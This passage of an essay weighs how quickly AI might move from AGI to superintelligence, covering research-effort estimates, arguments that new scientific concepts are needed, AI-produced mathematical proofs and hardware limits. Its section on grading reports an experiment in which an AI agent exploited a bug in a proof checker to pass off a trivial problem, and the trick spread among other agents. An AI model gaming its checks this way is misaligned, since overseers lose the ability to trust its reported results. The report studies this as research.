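The two lowest results are too low. ICLR began only in 2013, so its early growth is that of a new conference, and 194 authors is far too few for the whole field in 2000. The formula also assumes that growth was equally fast before the series starts. If growth was slower then, the formula underestimates both the number of researchers in those years and the total stock.

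NeurIPS attendance provides a check that doesn't rely on the formula, because the organisers give a figure for every year from 2010. The sixteen figures total 165,620, or 6.3 times the 2025 attendance. The ratio exceeds five partly because online attendance raised the figures for 2020 and 2021. Even on the generous assumption that a community of the 2010 size existed in every year back to 1956, the total rises only to nine times the 2025 figure. The AI winters hardly affect this result, because removing fourteen whole years at the 2010 level would subtract less than nine months of work at the 2025 rate.

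Recent years account for most of the attendance. The eight conferences from 2010 to 2017, which span both AlexNet and the transformer, drew 26,148 people in total, slightly fewer than the 2025 conference alone.

A fair range for the stock is five to twelve years at the present rate, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland's quick estimate of ten. The ratio of the stock to the present rate is more reliable than the headcounts behind it. A broad definition of "AI researcher" may give ten times as many people as a narrow one, but if it does so in every year, the ratio stays the same.

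Converting the ratio into researcher-years makes the answer uncertain again. A low estimate is 100,000 researcher-years, based on 20,000 people, about the number of reviewers at a leading conference, working for five years. A high estimate assumes that including China would bring Stanford HAI's total to a million people, and that they spend a quarter of their time on AI research. Over twelve years, that makes three million. A middle estimate uses the 100,000 attendances at the 16 conferences as a rough stand-in for the number of full-time researchers, which gives 700,000 over seven years. I wouldn't trust any of these to better than a factor of three.

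Seventy years of research would therefore take far fewer years at the present scale. Suppose that the step to superintelligence needs as much research as AI has had so far, that only humans do it, and that the work can be divided perfectly among them. With staffing frozen at today's level, the step would take five to twelve years. If effort kept growing at its past rate, the step would take as long as the total amount of research takes to double, which is about three and a half years at 20% growth and eight at 8%. The calculation doesn't show that the step is small, because it measures only the research already done, and the next step might need a tenth as much or a hundred times as much.

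### What the total leaves out

The stock leaves out chip engineers, as well as the mathematicians and neuroscientists whose results AI borrowed. Neuroscience had 886,074 authors with at least three papers in the dataset described above. Including everyone in these fields would add far more people than the AI total, but leaving them all out ignores where the artificial neuron came from. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates that doubling the density of chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

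A headcount also gives a first-year student the same weight as David Rumelhart. Fast growth brings in many beginners, and about a fifth of the submissions to ICLR in 2026 had no author who could review other papers, which the conference allows only for people with a publication record. If the average researcher's contribution fell by 3% a year, a headcount growing at 20% would mean real effort growing at 17%, and the stock would equal 5.9 present years instead of 5. Better tools, however, raise the average contribution, because a researcher with modern software can run more experiments than one who had to queue for a shared machine in 1965.

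The total researcher-years include failed and duplicated work, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, which contributed little to language models, and each separate invention of backpropagation. Researchers could have reached present AI with much less effort if they had known in advance what would work. But nobody knows what will work for the next step either, so a forecast should allow for failed work, and the full historical total is a better starting point than the researcher-years behind the successes alone.

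### Work that cannot be done side by side

Counting in researcher-years assumes that the work can be divided perfectly among researchers. That is true of parallel work, such as testing a hundred unrelated changes to a model, but not of serial work, in which each task depends on the result of the previous one.

Computer engineers describe the limit with Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work must be done in sequence and n times as many workers divide the rest perfectly, the work gets done 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n) times as fast. When s is a tenth, ten times as many researchers work 5.3 times as fast and a thousand times as many work 9.9 times as fast, and no number of researchers can work more than ten times as fast.

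Making one part of AI research faster speeds up the whole by a smaller factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that makes coding about 100 times as fast. They guess that research as a whole would be only about five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results and choose what to try next.

At least one recent series of advances was sequential, with each step building on earlier ones. It ran from attention (2014) through the transformer (2017), scaling laws (2020) and the forerunner of reasoning training (2022) to OpenAI's o1 (2024). The gaps shortened from three years to two, while attendance at NeurIPS grew more than sevenfold, so these dates don't suggest that seven times as many researchers find such ideas seven times as fast. Five dates picked with hindsight are weak evidence, though, and part of each gap was spent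 waiting for larger computers.

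## The view that superintelligence needs further scientific advances

An AI system could match people at nearly all cognitive work and still be far from superintelligence. On this view, AI would stay near human level until researchers made further discoveries, which might take decades and can't be scheduled. If the discoveries had to come one after another, there would be a limit to how much adding researchers could shorten the wait.

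The main reasons for this view come from how present systems learn. These systems get their concepts from human writing, and training improves them only where a person or a program can tell a better answer from a worse one. Both the concepts and the judgments are easier to supply below human level than above it.

### The people who hold it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out one version of this view in their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but slowly. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

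Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is to the word "intelligence". They split it into capability (roughly, what a system can do) and power (roughly, how far it can change the world around it), in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Human power has grown enormously since the Stone Age, although brains have barely changed, because people built better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so better AI raises the human level too, and AI may never gain the lead over humans that superintelligence requires.

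They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does at chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

Some arithmetic supports the forecasting prediction. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose that the best possible use of all available information gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. Over many such elections, a perfect forecaster would say 70% and average 0.21, while a decent one might say 60% and average 0.22. Without new information, no forecaster could expect to average below 0.21, however intelligent, which leaves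 little room to improve on a good human team.

Chance sets such a ceiling on some tasks, but nobody knows of one near human level for proving theorems or designing learning algorithms, which matter more for takeoff. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, also treats the two predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence because many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, in building and deploying it, and a better technical design can't remove them. They don't claim that AI capabilities will stop improving. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. He and Kapoor also think that the field is nowhere close to self-improving AI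 and may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves self-improving AI.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that most of a person's ability comes from language, books and tools that a whole civilisation built up. No human brain working alone has designed an intelligence greater than itself, and he saw no reason why a single machine should. Civilisation does improve itself, but gradually, because each further advance takes more effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, replied the same year that a chimpanzee raised among people still doesn't do science, so a difference in brains can matter a great deal.

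Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system must learn how the world behaves by observing it, and he works on models that predict the results of actions. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, estimated in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. In the same interview, he said self-driving cars were still "nowhere near done". Both are talking mainly about the path to AGI, so their views bear on superintelligence only indirectly. If AGI requires a new method, that method may not share the limits of language models.

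Some earlier predictions from this camp have failed. In 2022 LeCun said no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Chollet had used the ARC puzzles as evidence that language models couldn't handle unfamiliar problems, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on them. Because o3 had the extra reasoning training introduced with o1, the result is partly consistent with his view that next-token prediction alone wouldn't be enough.

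Optimists have done no better. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them, but radiologists are still in demand. Failures on both sides are a reason to distrust confident claims about what present methods can or can't achieve. None of these failed predictions was about general ability above human level, and nobody has a track record of predicting that.

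### Concepts that come from human text

Language models learn ideas such as force and causality from the writing of people who had already worked them out. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report by Genewein and colleagues, suspects that such models can't form fundamentally new concepts, a limit the report calls the abstraction barrier. A system with this limit could combine existing ideas faster than any person and remember far more of them, but would still be working with human ideas. If he is right, language models' recent gains on tests would reflect mastery of what people already know, and would slow as the models ran out of existing knowledge to learn.

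Lerchner's argument depends on a strong philosophical premise, that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to reality. Someone who doubts this premise can still worry about the barrier, because today's training rewards a model for predicting or producing text that makes sense in existing terms, and new concepts don't fit those terms at first.

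Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as they use today, but all of it reflects scientific knowledge from before Newton. The text contains no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

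They are probably right, but nobody alive before Newton could have passed the test either. Physicists needed 228 years to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, and they had the help of new instruments and measurements. The thought experiment is good evidence that old text isn't enough, but weaker evidence about a machine that can also make observations and run experiments.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving an AI system the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. This is a fairer test because it requires one step that a person did take, using evidence available at the time. In 2025 Hassabis said that current systems clearly could not do it. The test would be hard to run, because developers would have to remove all later physics from the training text and might not have enough left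 to train a capable model.

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three levels of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring within an existing set of ideas, and creating a new set. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Genewein and colleagues class that move as exploration because the rules of Go stayed the same. They also place most other AI achievements at the lower two levels, and suggest that creating new sets of ideas may be the defining requirement of superintelligence.

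Their own definition of superintelligence seems less demanding. It compares a system with a large, decade-long research effort, and most such efforts, even successful ones, don't produce anything like relativity. A machine could therefore meet the definition on most problems with great skill at the lower two levels, and the abstraction barrier would matter only for the rest.

New concepts must also be tested in the physical world, which limits how fast science can advance. Genewein and colleagues call this limit the embodied bottleneck. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough to skip the experiment. In 1964, Peter Higgs and others proposed the particle now named after him. Physicists confirmed its existence in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around, and faster thinking would have shortened that wait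 very little.

AI software is a partial exception to the need for physical experiments, because researchers can test a new learning method on a computer, even if large tests take time. That need would therefore slow progress in chips, robots and medicine more than in algorithms. An AI could become much better at mathematics and programming while its physics research advanced only as fast as laboratories could run experiments.

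### Grading work better than one's own

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. People can score attempts up to human level, but they may not be able to score better ones, just as a weak chess player can't tell which of two grandmasters' moves is better.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, which reduces the difficulty. Anyone can check a finished sudoku, even one they couldn't have solved, and a program can run code against tests. But nobody can quickly check whether a research direction will prove useful in five years, and much of the work of building a superintelligence depends on that kind of judgement.

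General ability is harder to measure than any single skill. Genewein and colleagues point out that testing their definition of superintelligence directly would be completely impractical, since it would need thousands of experts for years. Most existing tests compare AI with people, so they can't measure further progress once AI catches up. Developers might fail to recognise a superintelligence they had already built or, more likely, fail to tell which of two designs was closer to being one.

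Systems under strong optimisation also find the faults in a test. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, though nobody had told them to. The experimenters believe these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human.

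There are partial remedies. Contests between AI systems get harder as the opponents improve, so they remain useful above human level. AI could write new tests faster than people can. Developers could also set open-ended goals, such as progress in science, but feedback would be slow and infrequent. Genewein and colleagues consider measuring general ability above human level an unsolved problem, and they think self-improvement could stall or degenerate without a solution.

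This looks like a more serious obstacle to a fast takeoff than the abstraction barrier, because even an AI system that could have entirely new ideas would still need to know which ones to keep.

### Seven bottlenecks and four pathways

Genewein and colleagues see seven bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, including the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem. They pair each bottleneck with developments that could offset it.

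| Bottleneck | How it could hold AI back | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data grows more slowly than models need it to | Data from simulations, self-play and a model's own best answers |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips, energy and building sites can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks never reach AGI, whatever developers add to them | Research into new methods, with help from AI systems short of AGI |
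| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI that chooses better experiments and costs less to run |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems that learn human concepts can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, learning through interaction |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody has fast, reliable tests of general ability above human level | AI help with writing tests and giving feedback, which solves only part of the problem |
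| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits on AI progress | Economic, political and military competition |

They leave open whether these bottlenecks would stop progress for years or only slow it, but they lean towards a slowdown for the data wall and the increasing difficulty of research.

Only three of the seven obstacles concern missing scientific knowledge: the limits of neural networks, the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem. Money, energy and regulation could delay superintelligence for decades even if every scientific question had an answer, so a long takeoff would not by itself prove that further discoveries were necessary.

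The report also describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. They could run in parallel, and progress on one could speed up the others.

- Developers could scale up present methods with more computation, more data and larger models. Nobody knows how well added scale would turn into added ability. Searching through more possibilities fails in almost every serious problem, chess included, unless the system also judges well where to look.
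- Researchers could find a new paradigm for designing or training AI, though nobody can forecast when.
- Many AGI systems could form a group that is more capable than any member, as people do in companies and markets. Scientists understand poorly how such groups come to have abilities that their members lack.
- AI systems could improve their successors, through better designs, better training data or a better division of labour. The gains might explode, taper off quickly or do anything in between.

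If superintelligence needs further scientific advances, then only a new paradigm will work. For this to be true, the other three pathways would all have to fall short, which could happen to each of them. Scaling would have to bring diminishing returns, groups would have to be little better than their members, and self-improvement would have to stall for lack of good feedback or new ideas.

Theory gives no reason to expect a ceiling at human level. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of the report, define intelligence as average performance over every task that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. A task whose shortest description takes K bits gets a weight of 2^(−K), so a task with a description ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. The scale extends far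 beyond human ability, but it doesn't show how to build a system that would score that high. Genewein and colleagues find some support in this theory for using present methods to go beyond AGI, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

### AlphaZero and its perfect score

AI has already gone far beyond human knowledge in one kind of task. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without studying human games. Within a day of training, it played all three above human level.

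AlphaZero, which began by playing at random, used a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who would win. A search program used the network's output to look ahead, which usually led to a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the final result, so the next search started from better predictions and found even better moves.

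AlphaZero is evidence against the data wall and the idea that a system can't surpass its teachers. A model's performance tends to level off or get worse when it trains on its own unfiltered output. AlphaZero avoided this by using search to slightly improve each answer before the network learned from it. Genewein and colleagues think the same cycle could work for language models that spend extra computation on improving their answers.

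But AlphaZero had two advantages that most work doesn't offer. The rules of chess simulate the game perfectly, so AlphaZero could play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, and every game ended with an indisputable result. Its design was also made by people and stayed fixed throughout training. AlphaZero therefore shows that there is no general ceiling at human level, but it leaves open how far its method extends to work whose results can't be scored as reliably.

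### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the best available test of that, because it has endless open problems and a nearly perfect way to check answers. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time. Genewein and colleagues note that the proof covers the forced version, in which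 an outside force acts on the fluid.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved but notes the controversy around it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported a dispute over credit with mathematicians who had published machine-checkable proofs. OpenAI released its own proof the same day. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated before the announcement and that OpenAI denied all of them. A proof that relied on unpublished human work would be weaker evidence that AI can go beyond what people know.

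A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge has since found that the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code contains a different but valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The result therefore looks likely to stand, but the written proof lacks the machine check it appeared to have.

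OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One settles the Kakeya conjecture in every number of dimensions. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about turning a needle in as little space as possible. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case in 2025. OpenAI has published its proof and a Lean version of it.

Another result would disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, a Bulgarian news report, names Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams as leaders of the review. Impagliazzo and Paturi originally proposed the hypothesis. This proof is also public, with a Lean version, but Genewein and colleagues call it a candidate. If it holds, an AI has disproved something most specialists believed,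 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat human opinion.

The last result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and a proof that it predicts no massless particles, the so-called mass gap. OpenAI claims only the first. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI declared itself satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Its members checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines of code, expressed the right problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released.

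The Yang–Mills proof supports both sides. It builds on techniques that a human mathematician, Tadeusz Balaban, developed in the 1980s, but people had not finished the proof in the forty years since. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On his account, the field needed more skilled labour, which AI can supply, rather than a new concept.

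Witten sees no such groundwork for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". The AI results so far in 2026 are therefore strong evidence that AI can go beyond what people have proved, but weaker evidence that it can form new concepts. The proofs are so long and hard to read, though, that people may have missed new ideas in them.

### Many copies at human level

Superintelligence might not require any single system to be cleverer than a person. According to OpenAI, 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes proof (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). If every agent ran the whole time, the total is 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The comparison is rough because agents and people work at different speeds, and some agents probably duplicated each other's work.

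Running such groups will also get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even if spending on computing power stops growing. At that rate, a task that takes $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. If the trend continues, large groups of today's best systems could become ordinary tools without any further discovery in AI.

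AI groups would have some advantages over human ones. Companies need layers of managers because one person can listen to only a few others. An AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee, and copies of one system could share what they learned directly. But identical copies lack the variety that helps human groups, and mistakes could spread among them as fast as knowledge, the way cheating spread at the simulated conference.

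If civilisation is the real source of intelligence, as Chollet argues, a lone AGI would achieve little. But a million AGIs with libraries, computers and a division of labour would resemble a civilisation more than a single brain. His essay would then give little support to the view that AI will stop at human level, apart from its point that civilisations have so far improved themselves slowly.

Under DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, the most persuasive reply to this view is that groups of AGI copies could reach superintelligence without further scientific advances. The reply is weaker under the AI Futures Project's definition, which requires work far better than the best expert's.

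### Results that would count against each side

The view would lose much of its support if an AI system passed Hassabis's test or solved the mass gap problem without human groundwork. Either would be the kind of conceptual leap that the abstraction barrier rules out. Rapid progress in work that no program can score, such as choosing which research questions to pursue, would also weaken the argument from the evaluation problem.

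Narayanan and Kapoor's position needs a different test, because their comparison lets people use AI too. Genewein and colleagues mention a stricter definition of superintelligence that would settle the question, under which a system must perform about as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. Chess programs have reached that point, since a person and a program together could once beat the program alone, but now the person adds almost nothing. The same result in forecasting or scientific research would show that better tools no longer raise the human level.

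Narayanan also seems to have named a nearer-term test. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post about one of his interviews, he would reconsider his view if a general-purpose assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That would be evidence about how quickly models become useful products, but it would relate only loosely to superintelligence.

The prediction of a short takeoff can also be tested. It would look doubtful if AGI-level systems ran in large numbers for several years and stayed near the level of good human experts outside mathematics, programming and games. Researchers could run a smaller test now by giving the same hard problems to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand agents. If the results stopped improving at a hundred, adding more copies would not be a route to superintelligence, and the case for needing new discoveries would be much stronger.

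## The view that hardware set the pace and still does

On this view, AI's main ideas couldn't be put to use until computers got faster, so researcher-years are the wrong unit for measuring the step to superintelligence. Extra researchers, human or artificial, would mostly wait for chips, electricity and money.

### Forecasts from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that a human nervous system had about a million times the processing power of a typical computer at a major AI laboratory. He compared AI to flight. Aircraft with weak engines need near-perfect design, but "with enough power anything will fly", and builders can then refine a working machine. He expected human-equivalent computing power to cost a million dollars within about ten years.

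John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought existing computers could get there if somebody programmed them well enough. But he granted that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase.

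The ten-year forecast failed. It implied that a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) would cost about $1 by 1986, but Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the actual price in 1990 at $1,000. His new estimate in that paper started from robot vision programs, which needed about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS and expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also started from the brain's processing power, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

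These dates have held up much better. An H100, one of Nvidia's chips for AI, does up to 990 trillion operations a second, about ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, though it costs far more than the $1,000 he had in mind. But he was partly lucky, because he had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. Training a recent frontier model takes about 10^26 operations, which would take a computer that matched his figure for the brain 32,000 years. He expected training to be done on larger machines, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful, but even one of those would need 32 years.

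Moravec also attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI programs ran at roughly 1 MIPS throughout. Funding fell while the number of research groups grew, and each group bought cheaper machines. Supercomputers existed, but their owners wanted them for physics and code-breaking.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether, if hardware set the pace, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20, when computers become fast enough. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on computers would bring the date forward to year 17. Keeping only ten would bring it to year 14, but he didn't believe ten people could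 do enough trial and error in that time.

Hanson then pointed out that if any number of researchers could work in parallel without losing efficiency, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of them on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody could have done that in 1998, but AGI makes it a realistic possibility, at least for anyone with enough chips to run millions of AI researchers. Moravec himself conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a huge amount of computing power arrived overnight.

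### The methods that won

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argues that "general methods that leverage computation", mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers get quick results by building in expert knowledge when computing power is fixed. But computers become vastly more powerful over a slightly longer period, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those that rely on expert knowledge.

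Chess is his best-known example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what good players understand. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play beat the best Go players. In speech recognition, statistical methods that needed much more computation outperformed programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

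Sutton is explaining which ideas won, though, not when people had them. Chess programs also improved through better algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a review by Katja Grace of several fields, including chess and Go, in which gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Algorithms would then account for a third to a half of the combined improvement. Grace warned that the figures were probably optimistic, since researchers tend to measure the problems where progress is fast.

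The kind of machine matters as well as its speed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes an idea as winning the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Ordinary processors work through complicated instructions and fetch data over a single channel from memory, so they handle a neural network's large matrix multiplications poorly. Researchers asked for highly parallel machines in the early 1980s, but most of the special computers that companies then built suited logic programs, and without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them.

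Graphics chips solved the problem, though they were designed for another purpose. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

### What a frontier model would have cost in 1946

Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson of MIT FutureTech calculate what 10^26 operations, roughly the amount needed to train a model like Claude Opus, would cost on ENIAC (the US Army's pioneering electronic computer), on the Titan supercomputer and on H100 chips at today's rental price. They leave out the cost of finding the ideas and the data.

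| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | Rented H100s, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $487,000 | $97 million | $1.50 per chip per hour |
| Power draw | 150 kW | 8,200 kW | included in rent |
| Electricity per kWh | $0.02 | $0.06 | included in rent |
| Working life | 9 years | 7 years | not needed |
| Peak operations per second | 500 | 2.7 × 10^16 | 9.9 × 10^14 per chip |
| Share of peak achieved | 100% | 25% | 40% |
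| Cost of 10^26 operations, 2026 dollars | $9 × 10^21 | $12 billion | $105 million |

ENIAC's electricity over nine years comes to about $237,000, which brings its lifetime cost to $724,000, or $12.2 million in 2026 dollars. It could do 1.4 × 10^11 operations in that time, so each operation cost about a hundredth of a cent. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $9 × 10^21, or 70 million times the world's present annual output.

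Titan cost $127 million over its lifetime, including electricity, for 1.5 × 10^24 operations. At that price, 10^26 operations would cost $8.5 billion in the dollars of the time, or $12 billion today. One H100 does 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take 70 million chip-hours.

The cost fell by a factor of about 7 × 10^11 between 1946 and 2012, and by a further factor of 114 by 2026. (The essay gives the first fall as "719 trillion-fold", which is a thousand times too high.) The cost fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year up to 2012 and about 1.4 a year since, so the pace has hardly changed.

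Some of the assumptions are rough, such as ENIAC running without a break for nine years. The 25% figure for Titan is based on answers from two AI models. Titan's speed is also for high-precision arithmetic, whereas the H100's is for the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. A tenfold error would not change the conclusion about 1946, but it could matter a good deal for 2012, when a government could have afforded $12 billion and many companies could have afforded $1.2 billion.

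The thousandfold error also affects FutureTech's claim that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment between 1946 and 2012. The correct figure is about 1.7 times. The argument that efficiency mattered more may still hold, because the growth rates FutureTech uses for investment, 1.5 times a year before 2012 and 4.3 since, look like rates for the computation in a training run rather than the money spent on it. Genewein and colleagues put recent growth in training computation at about 4 times a year, with spending contributing a factor of 2.5. If so, cheaper hardware accounts for all the growth in computation before 2012 and higher spending for most of it since, as FutureTech set out to show.

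### Gains that appear only at large scale

MIT FutureTech acknowledges that some ideas came late. It argues that researchers would have found them sooner with better machines, because impressive results show which directions are worth pursuing and attract people and money. In 1990, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr were already complaining that slow computers kept neural networks small.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which shares an author with the essay, offers experimental evidence that algorithms depend on hardware. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors trained small transformers, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same score. Most replacements raised the computation needed by less than a factor of two. An LSTM, the type of recurrent network that language researchers commonly used before the transformer,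 needed 7.9 times as much computation as the best modern design. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves gives a 77-fold gap at 2017 computing budgets. At 2023 budgets, switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size against data cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain. At a budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only twentyfold.

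The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, so the older design may be better than it looks. Still, the two changes kept their majority share when the researchers varied the difference between the two curves by 25% in either direction.

The paper also shows how growth in hardware can look like progress in algorithms. A series of transformers that differ only in training computation seems to gain about 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when compared with LSTMs, even though the transformer algorithm never changes.

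Better training data is a rival explanation for the measured gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design since 2019 with improvements in training text. On what they call a naive interpretation, most of the progress up to 2024 came from collecting and filtering text better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most of it. Filtering text is ordinary work that a large staff can divide up, so this explanation would count against the hardware view. But the model designs Patel and Han compared, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, are all transformers, so their result leaves out the gain from replacing LSTMs.

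Much of the progress can't be credited to either computing power or the transformer alone, because each made the other far more valuable. Without the transformer, developers would have needed 352 times as much computation, and at the usual rate of price decline they would have waited about 15 years for it. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without today's computing power.

### Chips, power and capital after AGI

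If this dependence continues, an AGI with excellent ideas but a fixed stock of chips could soon do little more with those ideas. Suppose superintelligence takes 1,000 times as much training computation as AGI, a number invented for illustration. If hardware and spending keep growing at the rates that Genewein and colleagues give, developers would reach that amount in about five years. If spending stopped growing, they would need 17 years. Better algorithms would shorten both times, but perhaps by less than past trends suggest. Some improvements help only at large scale and may look useless in a small test, so a shortage of chips would make them harder to find.

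MIT FutureTech describes three possible futures for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings about dramatic and lasting economic growth:

- It needs only a few more factors of ten in computation, and investors pay for them before they see a return.
- It needs more than that, but AI earns enough along the way for spending to keep growing fairly quickly.
- It needs many more factors of ten, larger models don't pay for themselves, and developers wait decades for cheaper hardware.

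The same three could follow AGI, though the last seems less likely then. A system that can do most cognitive work should earn a lot of money, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a loop in which AI raises output and the output pays for more chips.

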